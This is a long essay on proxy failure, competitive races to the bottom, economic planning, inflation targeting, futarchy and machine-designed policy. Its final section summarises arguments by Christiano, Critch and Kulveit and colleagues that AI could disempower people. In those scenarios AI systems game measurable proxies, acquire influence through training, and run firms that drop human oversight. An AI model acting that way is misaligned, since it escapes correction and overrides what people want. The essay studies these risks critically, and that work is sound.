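Braganza also let participants change direction themselves. They settled almost at once, about twice as far from pure score-chasing as before, which supports giving professionals some control over their methods. All of this assumes that people keep caring as much as they did at the start. Herzog and colleagues describe employees who stopped believing in their firm's aims as it expanded, which suggests that this assumption can fail. The compromise would then move towards the measure.

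### Selection on those who set the measure

Competition can also work against people who choose bad measures. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats cases from government, the brain and animal courtship as one phenomenon, called proxy failure. The pressure comes from rewarding a measure that people can raise without serving the goal. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the reward, then released them when the scheme ended.

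This pressure does not always make a measure useless. Grades can inflate and still rank students in the right order, and some signals are impossible to fake. John and colleagues argue that a measure also diverges less from its goal when whoever sets the measure has to compete. A firm that pays bonuses for useless work loses money and may fall behind a rival that rewards useful work, whereas a ministry has no rival and can keep a bad target for years.

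I find this convincing for measures inside a firm, but selection cannot create a better measure, and it protects only what the market rewards. If a chain of care homes can make money by neglecting residents whose families rarely visit, competition will push it towards bonuses that are better for profit, and the residents may be worse off.

Fernández-Dols (2024) objects to speaking of failure at all in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a commentary published with the article. He argues that goals such as good education have several meanings, as Manheim also pointed out, so there is usually no standard for judging whether a number succeeds or fails. This is a fair warning against sweeping claims that schools or universities have lost sight of their purpose. The objection is weaker where the goal is concrete, as in Hanoi, where officials wanted fewer rats and got more.

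### From losing some values to losing all of them

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is the best-known general statement of the argument. Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for a system that everyone hates and nobody controls. When people compete for one thing, somebody finds they can get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest have to do the same or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. Alexander expects this to continue until "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

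Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a commentary on the essay, gives a small example. Local state schools moved the start of the school year from late to early August to gain teaching time before the tests. Once every school has done this, none will have an advantage, and families will have lost their August holidays.

Selection can remove some values in this way, as it did in the college example, but it could remove all of them only if every value were a handicap in the competition. Alexander notes that people often compete by offering things that others want, and that cruelty can be inefficient. A firm that never let its staff sleep would produce very little, so competition will not eliminate sleep, though it may eliminate any rest beyond what output requires. *Moloch*, a reply to the essay, asks whether success requires one quality or a minimum level of several. A politician who can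 win on appearance alone may drop all substance, but one who also needs the votes of people who care about substance has to keep some.

People must also fail to notice the loss, or be unable to act on it. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick. Growers could profit from it only until customers or regulators found out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, replies that poisons do not keep getting into the coffee, and he answers Alexander's other examples in the same way: most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. These quick observations can't rule out a slow decline, but they count against the idea that institutions have to make any sacrifice that makes them more competitive.

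Mowshowitz's main objection, in a sequel called *Perfect Competition*, is that no real market is perfectly competitive. He accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything it does not reward, but it requires many sellers of identical products, free entry and exit, and fully informed buyers. A bakery with loyal customers, for example, can pay its staff a little more than its rivals do. He adds that markets people cannot easily leave, such as ride-sharing, may be even harsher than perfect competition.

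He adds that a system that has sacrificed everything has no reserves. People stop maintaining infrastructure and raising children, and the next shock brings the system down and makes room for something better. This does little to help those who live through the collapse, and it depends on shocks continuing and on nobody propping up the failing institutions. Mowshowitz concedes that the danger would be much greater in a technologically advanced world where little changed any more.

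Alexander regards coordination as the only lasting way to escape such competition. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is more hopeful about coordination, because firms, unlike genes, can foresee the consequences of competing. For example, PayPal and its rival X.com merged in 2000 because they feared that a financial crash would ruin both before either won. But customers may not welcome such agreements.

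Nintil also points out that some owners of unsafe factories may not care about their workers, and so are not trapped. Selection makes such owners more common because it favours people who don't mind the sacrifice. By year 30 of the college example, 92% of students attend colleges whose heads may never have thought pastoral care was worth the money. The heads of the 30% colleges would have rejected that outcome, but hardly any of them still have students. Anyone claiming that no participant wants the outcome would have to show that the remaining heads regret it too.

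## Whether a government can be steered by maximising an objective

A government that wanted to protect pastoral care in the training colleges would have to decide how much that care is worth compared with exam results, and later find out whether its policy was working. Some economists and engineers have hoped to do this for a whole society by writing down an objective, working out which policies raise it most, and adjusting the policies as results come in. Each stage is difficult for a different reason.

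### Choosing the objective

A government that wants to maximise what its citizens want has to combine their rankings of the options into a single ranking. Majority voting cannot always do this. On the committee of Ann, Ben and Cara, one majority prefers a to x, another prefers x to b, and a third prefers b to a, so majority voting ranks none of the three options best.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules share the problem. *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, an encyclopedia entry, lists his four conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank that option higher. How it ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two. There must be no person whose ranking always prevails. With three or more options, no rule that produces a consistent ranking meets all four conditions.

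One escape is to give up the first condition. According to Econlib, the economists Amartya Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik specified patterns of preference under which majority preferences never form a cycle. For example, if voters disagree only about the size of a single budget, and each prefers sums closer to her own ideal, the middle voter's ideal beats every other sum in a majority vote. This helps less with a real budget, which has many parts, because McKelvey's theorem applies once there are two or more.

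Sen's main reply was that Arrow's framework uses too little information. Suppose three people vote on taking £10 from one of them and giving £5 to each of the others. The vote is two to one in favour whether the loser is a millionaire or is going hungry, and a rule that uses only the rankings treats both cases the same. If the government can compare people's welfare, it can rank options by total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off person. Both methods give consistent rankings without giving anyone a dictator's power.

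More detailed information also improves measures. In *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, an extract from his 1998 Nobel lecture, Sen notes that governments have traditionally measured poverty by counting the people below a poverty line. A government that tried to reduce this count would help people just below the line and neglect the poorest, much as Chicago's schools neglected pupils far below the pass mark. Recording how far each person is below the line removes that incentive.

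Sen's reply shows that a reasonable objective can exist, but not which one to use. A policy that raises the welfare of the best-off person by 10 and lowers that of the worst-off by 1 increases total welfare but harms the worst-off. Citizens would still have to choose whether to judge policies by total welfare or by the position of the worst-off, and they may disagree.

Choosing an objective for a planned economy is also an enormous task. Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that planners need to know how many towels they would give up for one more nappy, and the same for every other pair of goods. No one has preferences that complete, so planners would have to make most of them up. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would then fill in the details, which involve values as much as the summaries do. Planners could instead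 take the trade-offs from market prices, as McAllester (2026) does in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* for an imagined economy without human workers. Prices can be observed, but they reflect what people can pay. Shalizi therefore objects that an economy that maximises priced output gives the whims of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor.

### Gathering the information and computing the plan

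Once a government has settled on an objective, it needs a way to maximise it. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who had been asked to plan production for the plywood industry, found a general method for maximising a weighted sum of outputs with limited resources. This method is now called linear programming.

Suppose, for example, that a small workshop has 120 machine hours and 120 kg of wood. A chair takes 1 hour and 2 kg, a table takes 2 hours and 1 kg, and each is worth 3. The best plan is to make 40 of each, for a total value of 240. One more machine hour or one more kilogram of wood would raise that total by 1. These increases are called the shadow prices of machine time and wood. A manager who knows them can judge a new product without seeing the rest of the plan. A shelf that needs 2 hours and 2 kg would use resources worth 4, so making one that is worth only 3 would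 lower the total.

Shadow prices therefore let planners delegate. McAllester notes the irony that a Soviet economist is generally credited with showing that the most efficient production is decentralised. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed something similar in the 1930s. A planning board would announce prices, then raise them for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main difficulty in planning an economy is that the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people and change all the time. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together items that differ in location and quality. Market prices pass on just enough of this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises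 and its users use less of it, although most of them never learn why.

Some people also have a reason to hide what they know. A factory manager who reports his true capacity gets a harder plan, so he is tempted to understate it, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way of dealing with such lies. Even honest records needed cleaning. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) cites a Soviet-era researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

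Computing the plan is a separate problem, though C4SS, a think tank, remarks that people often conflate the two. Shalizi's estimate of its difficulty starts from the best general guarantee for linear programming, under which the time needed grows roughly as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>, where *n* is the number of variables. The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously allowed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan must also say where each product should be. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and

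1,000<sup>3.5</sup> ≈ 30 billion,

so the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Computing only the prices is no shortcut, because it is as hard as computing the plan.

The case against planning is weaker now that size alone no longer puts a plan out of reach. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) report solving a problem with 13.6 billion variables in just under 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors. They used a method that improves an approximate solution in many steps that each take little computation, and checked the answer separately. Their result is compatible with Shalizi's figure, which came from an upper limit for arbitrary problems.

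The structure of the problem might still make it hard to solve. The record problem was an artificial one about moving goods through a network, with only about 2 million constraints and three coefficients per variable. On older processors, the same software took eight hours to solve a problem with 32 million variables about locating heat sources, and it did not solve a harder version of the same size. An economy also has fixed costs, such as the fuel and crew a flight needs even if it carries few passengers. With fixed costs, a plan halfway between two feasible plans may not be feasible, and no known method solves such problems quickly in general.

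Large firms plan a great deal, but they have aids that a government planning everything would lack. Some writers think these firms have already answered Hayek. *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) describes the argument of Phillips and Rozworski's book *The People's Republic of Walmart*, that Walmart and Amazon run planned economies on a scale that would have been implausible in the mid-twentieth century. But these firms buy and sell at prices they did not have to compute, and customers who dislike the result can shop elsewhere. The firms also have profit as an objective, which Shalizi calls "both unambiguous and blinkered".

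A more direct challenge comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters process more of it. In their model, a firm has *N* local managers, and headquarters can handle the affairs of *K* of them. Let *λ* be how many times more productive a manager's investment becomes when headquarters coordinates it, and *α* the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is more efficient if

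*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* = 0.5, coordination has to make investment three times as productive if headquarters can handle only 50 cafés, but 1.5 times as productive if it can handle all 100. More computing power can therefore give the centre the advantage, even if nothing else changes.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge, such as rare cases and unusual tastes, will remain hard to transfer, and that people may want humans to make certain decisions. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. However, their model is about who owns the assets used in production. In it, all parties gain from a larger surplus, and the value of output is given. The model supports the view that AI could help a government find out which trucks are half empty. It gives much less reason to think AI could help the government learn what citizens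 want the trucks to carry, or deal with officials who gain from misreporting.

### Acting on several targets at once

A government with a plan needs ways to carry it out. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed that it generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central bank sets an interest rate *r*, and that

inflation = 5 − *r*, unemployment = 3 + 0.5*r*.

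An interest rate of 3 brings inflation to its target of 2 but leaves unemployment at 4.5. If the government also wants unemployment at 4, no interest rate achieves both. Suppose it can also change public spending by *g*, where each unit raises inflation by 0.5 and lowers unemployment by 1. A rate of about 3.3 with extra spending of about 0.7 then hits both targets.

A government needs as many instruments as targets only if it must hit every target exactly. If it maximises a single objective instead, it can use fewer instruments and accept a compromise, such as inflation of 2.5% and unemployment of 4.25%. It can also create new instruments, such as a separate tax on pollution. But two instruments that affect every target in the same proportions count as one, and an instrument may have to change by more than is politically possible. The calculation also assumes that the equations stay the same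 when the government uses them to set policy.

### When people see the policy coming

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the equations economists use to predict a policy's effects usually stop fitting when the policy changes. Economists estimate these equations from data produced under past policies, when people made their plans with those policies in mind, and a new policy leads people to change their plans. This resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, but it does not require a bad measure or any gaming.

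Suppose higher inflation reduces unemployment only if it takes people by surprise:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

In old data, unexpected inflation may make it look as if each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point. If a government acts on this and raises inflation permanently, people come to expect it. Unemployment then returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at its higher level.

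Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott drew a more troubling conclusion in 1977. Suppose the government in this example understands all of this and wants to minimise

inflation² + (unemployment − 3)².

If people expect no inflation, keeping it at zero gives a score of 4, while surprise inflation of 1 improves the score to 2. People can see that the government is tempted to do this, so they stop expecting zero. Inflation settles only at 2, where another surprise would no longer improve the score. Unemployment is then back at 5, and the score is 8. The government has made the best choice every year, yet its score is twice as bad as if it could only have chosen zero. The public may well be worse off too, so the outcome is plausibly one that no participant wants.

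Lucas's followers responded by building models from things that should change less with policy, such as preferences and technology. These models are only as reliable as their assumptions about what stays the same. Kydland and Prescott proposed a rule that people can trust the government to keep. The rule limits how freely the government can maximise its objective, so that it achieves that objective better.

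### Correcting errors

Every stage so far can go wrong, so much depends on noticing and correcting errors. The law of requisite variety, formulated by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), limits what any controller can do. Suppose twelve kinds of disturbance can hit a system, and each has a different effect under any given response. A controller with three responses can reduce the possible effects to four at best, and would need twelve responses to hold the result steady. Shalizi applies the law to dictators, who avoid the problem of combining many people's preferences but have no more capacity than anyone else to form views about everything in the economy.

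Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, used the law to argue that the centre cannot match the variety of what happens in every factory, so local units should handle most of it themselves and report only what they cannot handle. From 1971 Beer helped Chile's socialist government build Project Cybersyn, which collected production figures from state factories by telex, used statistics to pick out the unusual ones, and passed a problem upwards only if the level below had not solved it. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge whether it improved production.

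*trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a blog post on Goodhart's law, recommends Beer's "resource bargain", in which the centre specifies what it wants and how much a unit may spend, and leaves the method to the unit. The post argues that Goodhart's law affects only intermediate measures, and that numbers like smallpox cases or inflation are safe because they are what people care about. A reader replies that a government sees only *reported* smallpox cases, which it can reduce by testing less. China's accident ceilings support this objection, because people certainly care about deaths. The bargain works only where the centre trusts the unit or can check its results, and the post concedes that very few managers can rely on a completely trustworthy unit.

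### Tonnes, herds and whales

Soviet planners set targets for physical output. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan counted output in tonnes.

In the same year Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state by the end of the year. Officials slaughtered breeding stock and dairy cows, took animals from private households and bought meat in other regions. They declared success, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. The next year deliveries collapsed because too few animals were left, and he killed himself. Larionov and his superiors had wanted the success, but the loss of the herds benefited nobody, and by then changing the target could not restore them.

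Soviet whaling fleets had annual targets too. Their crews earned bonuses for exceeding the plan, and planners tended to raise it after a good season. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham reconstructed the true catches from surviving records and estimate that the fleets killed about 180,000 whales that the Soviet Union never reported. The crews used only part of many carcasses. The whalers were paid and the ministry met its plan, but the whale populations they both depended on crashed.

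Such cases show what output targets can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, since people remember the absurd ones. The Soviet system also produced steel and tanks in great quantities when its leaders wanted quantity above all. The targets failed worst where quality, variety or next year's stock mattered, and where buyers could not refuse what they were sent.

### From the money supply to inflation

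Goodhart's law came from the failure of monetary relationships in the 1970s, and the British government soon gave it another test. In 1980 the government announced growth targets for the next several years for a broad measure of money that included deposits. The first-year target was 7% to 11%, but money grew by nearly 20%. The government had recently lifted controls on banks and on moving money abroad, so people and banks held money for new reasons, and money growth no longer tracked spending.

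Inflation nevertheless fell from over 20% in 1980 to about 5% in 1983, while unemployment rose to around three million. High interest rates, a strong pound and the recession brought inflation down even though the government badly missed its money supply target. Hitting it would have required an even harsher squeeze. Ministers revised the targets, gave them less weight, and dropped the one for broad money in the mid-1980s. They could do so because they could observe inflation directly, without inferring it from the money supply.

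New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 started a different approach, in which the government sets a target for inflation itself and leaves the central bank to choose how to meet it. As *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* notes, Goodhart was one of the act's international advisers, so he is unlikely to have believed that every target fails. Canada followed in 1991 and Britain in 1992. British inflation averaged about 13% a year in the 1970s and about 2% between 1993 and 2020.

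It is harder to show that the targets caused this. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell more in the seven, but it had started higher there. After allowing for this, they found no clear benefit from targeting. Some countries without targets, such as Germany and the United States, already had central banks that took inflation seriously, so the comparison shows only that a formal target is not the only way to make a clear commitment, not that such a commitment is useless.

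Inflation remained a usable measure after decades as a target. Central banks do not compile the figures, and a government that takes control of them can make them unreliable. Argentina's government took control of its figures in 2007, after which official inflation was around 10% while private estimates were often above 20%. The target can also work through people's reactions. If firms and unions believe that inflation will return to 2%, they set prices and wages accordingly, which makes it easier to bring inflation back to that level. In the example with expected inflation, this corresponds to people believing that inflation will be zero.

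The inflation after 2021 was the hardest test of inflation targeting. Supply problems after the pandemic, strong spending and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine pushed British inflation to 11.1% in October 2022. Many central banks reacted late. British inflation was back at 2% by May 2024, but prices were then more than a fifth higher than at the start of 2021, and the target did not require anyone to reverse that. Long-term expectations in surveys had moved much less than inflation, which suggests people still believed in the target. Energy prices also fell, so central bank policy does not explain all of the fall in inflation. Higher interest rates could not increase the supply of gas, and keeping inflation at 2% throughout 2022 would have taken a deep recession.

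An inflation target also leaves out a lot, including financial stability. Before the 2008 financial crisis, inflation was close to target in many countries while banks took on dangerous debts. Governments responded by giving regulators other instruments for financial stability, as Tinbergen's rule recommends.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a way to steer a government by a much broader objective. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate its value with and without a given policy. The government would adopt the policy if the estimate was higher with it. The authorities would refund bets on the course not taken. Traders would have a reason to reveal knowledge that is scattered among them, which answers part of Hayek's objection.

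Critics say that the prices measure the wrong probability. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, explains that an outcome can be more or less likely *if you observe* a choice than *if you make* it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of an election in which an enemy leader's survival makes both a war and one candidate's victory more likely. Traders therefore associate her victory with war, even though it would not cause one.

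Suppose a stimulus always adds 1 point to economic growth, and that a recession is as likely as not. Without the stimulus, growth would be −2% in a recession and 3% otherwise. Traders expect the government to learn which is coming, and then to adopt the stimulus in 80% of recessions and 20% of good years. Expected growth is

- with the stimulus: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0%
- without it: 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = 2%.

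The market makes a helpful policy look harmful, because people mostly use it in bad times.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. If officials can trade on what they know and the decision follows at once, the price already reflects that information. In the example, traders who know that a recession is coming would compare −1% with −2% and favour the stimulus. The government could also make some decisions at random, so that adopting a policy is not evidence of anything else.

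Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's examples with a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A contract on a coin pays $1 if it lands heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Everyone knew that B's type would be revealed a day before the market closed. Traders bid B far above A, because they would get their money back if B turned out to always land tails. The bias had gone by the time the market closed.

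It need not go if the closing time is uncertain. Suppose the market is equally likely to close before the revelation or after it. B's price is then the chance that it is flipped and lands heads, divided by the chance that it is flipped:

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

Choosing B over A barely lowers the chance of heads here. But if B had only a 45% chance of heads, its price would still be 62 cents, and a decision based on a market that closed early would favour it over a coin with a 60% chance. Hanson would hold a separate market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. This remedy is sound in theory, but a government facing sudden crises may struggle to keep new information from arriving between the last trade and the decision.

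Trials so far come from organisations that run on cryptocurrency. In early 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network, let forecasters choose which projects should receive grants, to compare their choices with those of its usual Grants Council. The trial measured growth in the value of assets that users deposited with each project. It ran for three weeks without real money. According to the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, deposits in the forecasters' choices grew more over about three months, but the difference came from one project that the council had ranked just too low to fund.

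Council members objected strongly. One participant replied to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* that the market had predicted growth of about $239 million, while the projects achieved about $31 million. Council members had also received little more than a list of names. A comment on *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* adds that most of the movement came from asset prices, and that the outlier lost value when measured in the cryptocurrency ether. These objections come from the people who lost the contest, but they are specific and mostly right about the design. A trial with play money and one decisive outlier is weak evidence about whether the market chose well. It does show that a measure in dollars can rise because the currency people have deposited rises in price.

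MetaDAO, another cryptocurrency organisation, uses futarchy for real decisions, with the price of an organisation's token as the measure. At least a dozen teams had joined by the time Blockworks published *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. The article suggests that the method suits only decisions large enough to move that price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways someone could raise the price attached to their own proposal without creating matching value, and concludes that people still have to screen proposals. MetaDAO has a similar safeguard, as Blockworks reports that any three members of a group of six can remove or cancel proposals.

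### Policies designed by machine learning

Under futarchy, people predict a policy's effects, whereas a computer can test thousands of policies in a simulation. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues built a small world in which simulated workers gather materials, trade and build houses. A second program set income tax rates to maximise the product of equality and output, while the workers learned to do well under each new tax. In an early version, the program's taxes scored about 16% better than those from a leading economic formula. Some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Because the workers respond to each policy, the method addresses the Lucas critique inside the simulation, but it cannot show that real workers would respond the same way.

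Raphael Koster and colleagues included real people in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, also from 2022. Players with unequal starting funds decided how much to invest in a common pot, and a program learned to share out the proceeds in a way that would win the players' votes. Its method partly compensated those who had started with less and gave little to those who had invested only a small share of their funds. Most players voted for it over several standard methods, including equal shares. The objective came from the players, but their votes concerned one small game whose rules and payoffs they could fully understand.

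In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), the same group studied how to manage a shared resource. A program handed out funds that players could keep or partly return, and the returned funds supplied the next round. The program learned to give generously when funds were plentiful and to cut allocations to defectors temporarily, which sustained the pool better than standard rules did. The researchers then studied its strategy and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, instead used language models both to play taxpayers with realistic backgrounds and to propose tax rates. This makes large experiments easier to run, but the results are evidence about real taxpayers only as far as the models behave like them.

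By June 2026 such comparisons covered entire simulated economies. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computer planner with two kinds of market in artificial worlds of 150 sectors. The planner wins in every world, with an average loss of about 0.11 in the worlds set aside for testing, against 0.27 for the better market. Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning. The planner knows which products each sector needs and the firms do not, about 41% of sectors in a typical world have no firm at all, and the code sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The test worlds also largely resemble the training worlds. A machine-designed policy can look excellent because the simulation leaves out what would have gone wrong.

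### Why one number worked for inflation

Inflation targets have succeeded partly because the figures are honest, and partly because inflation is much closer than the money supply to what people care about. Britain's money supply mattered only because of its link with inflation, and when that link broke it stopped being useful without anyone having to falsify it. An inflation target depends on one fewer relationship that policy can disturb. Even a direct target can be met in a harmful way, however. Ryazan's meat was real food, but the region could deliver it by using up next year's herd. No central bank can do much the same with inflation for long without someone noticing.

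A central bank's task is also narrow. Shops and customers decide what to produce and what a towel is worth compared with a nappy, so the bank needs only a few facts and one main instrument. Soviet planners tried to do with numbers what buyers do when they refuse a heavy chandelier. Futarchy and machine-designed taxes fall between the two, because they leave most choices to individuals but need a measure of welfare broad enough to govern by. Their trials have used a token price, three months of deposits or a game lasting a few rounds. No trial has shown that a government can maximise a broad measure of welfare for years without the problems that ruined narrower measures.

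Inflation targeting also has critics with the power to act. Legislators can change a central bank's target, and voters who see prices rising faster than the official figures can complain, switch party or ask for higher wages. Britain's ministers, whose careers depended on what voters thought of inflation and unemployment, dropped the money-supply target. A farmer in Ryazan who saw breeding cows going to slaughter knew the plan was failing, but he had no vote that could stop it and no way to refuse.

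## The argument that people could lose control without anyone choosing it

The farmer in Ryazan had no vote, but the Soviet state still needed people like him to raise its cattle. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence has kept economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could end it by making people unnecessary. Their version of the argument is the fullest, and it draws on many earlier writers. Two of the main earlier works are shorter pieces, one about measures and one about competition between firms.

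### Better at whatever can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers. The first of his two stories starts from the difference between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that can't. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would bring about the society Bob wants, because that requires understanding why policies work. Likewise, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives.

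Machine learning makes a great many attempts and keeps whatever raises a score, so Christiano expects it to help far more with measurable goals than with others. Firms, police forces and governments would become very good at raising their measures, which would gradually stop reflecting what people want. This is a Goodhart-style argument, mostly of the extremal variant. Reported crime may be a fair guide to actual crime while police have only ordinary ways of lowering it, but may become a poor one once software can find every way to discourage people from reporting. People who suspected that something was wrong would depend on similar systems for information and advice.

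In Christiano's second story, AI systems acquire influence because their training happened to reward it, and they eventually come into conflict with people. This is closer to the takeovers Bales describes than to an outcome nobody was aiming for.

Christiano did not think either story was the most likely future. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want. He also conceded that the period in his first story could be brief. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that half-aligned AI seemed unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned systems would use them to build better ones and to undo things like feeds that maximise clicks. People who could no longer do this would lose nearly all control.

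### Firms that stop checking with people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, adds competition to the argument. In its main scenario, software firms sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. They replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that consumers are harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people cannot stop the companies without losing what they need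 to live. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but countries with loose rules boom, and the others loosen theirs or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where it hardly matters who is in front, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the rest. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI might affect the outcome as little as distracting one walker. Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their shared ending illustrates his idea but doesn't test it.

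The story depends on selection, because slower companies lose business, and on a collective action problem, because each board would prefer that all of them slowed down. Christiano objected that a company with aligned AI could be just as fast and still pay its profits to shareholders, who could spend them on farmland and clean water. Competition therefore doesn't explain why nobody gets to use the proceeds, although it does explain why companies produce and invest so much.

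Critch answered with the example of a board that at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them, while wishing that no other board would do the same. Each step like this leaves the company a little further from what its board wants. Critch and Christiano agreed that supporting people would cost an automated economy very little in the long run, but Critch thought that early on, companies that ignored human values could quickly overtake the rest. Which of them is right therefore depends on how much speed a company gives up by keeping people involved, which neither could measure.

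### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use both mechanisms but add a third, which they consider more important. They call any system aligned, whether it is an AI or an economy, to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument consists of six claims:

| Claim | Kind of argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they always will. | Starting point |
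| 2. People keep them in line explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human work and thought. | Bargaining power |
| 3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. | Loss of bargaining power |
| 4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. | Goodhart, or an externality |
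| 5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse. | Connects the other claims |
| 6. If several systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. | Conclusion |

People have bargaining power if they can make others lose something by withdrawing. A strike, for instance, works because it stops the factory. Suppose the king of a remote island has no rivals and lives on a tax on its farmers, and then somebody finds oil. He can now pay his guards without the farmers, so he has less reason to repair their roads or listen to their complaints. The farmers are worse off only because he no longer needs them. Losing bargaining power therefore differs from the other mechanisms, because it can happen without anyone mistaking a measure for a goal, failing to cooperate or competing.

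The third claim is conditional, and none of the six explains why anyone would stop needing people. The paper argues separately for each domain that this would happen, mainly because of competition. Selection and collective action problems therefore explain why institutions would replace people, and the loss of bargaining power explains why replacing them would be dangerous. Someone can accept either explanation without the other.

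### The economy, and two degrees of disempowerment

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour. A woman who buys a coffee relies on farmers, hauliers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest, and she can pay them because somebody pays her to work.

So far, machines have taken over narrow tasks and people have moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could compete with people in nearly all mental work, including whatever new work appears. Companies can copy software cheaply and run it all night without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. A company that insists on human oversight would lose ground to those that don't, so selection would again favour companies without it. The change could begin before AI can do a job. If people expect AI to take the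 job over, students have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of trained people would make AI more attractive, so the expectation would help cause the change.

As wages shrink, people lose bargaining power as workers, because a strike no longer stops production. They also lose it as customers, because a company loses little revenue when people with little money boycott it.

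In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, even though they may grow richer. Suppose people directly control half of all wealth and AI systems manage the other half with little human say. If the people's half grows by 5% a year and the AI-managed half by 8%, then after 50 years people will be more than eleven times as rich as before and ordinary economic statistics will have looked excellent throughout, but people's share of wealth will have fallen to about a fifth.

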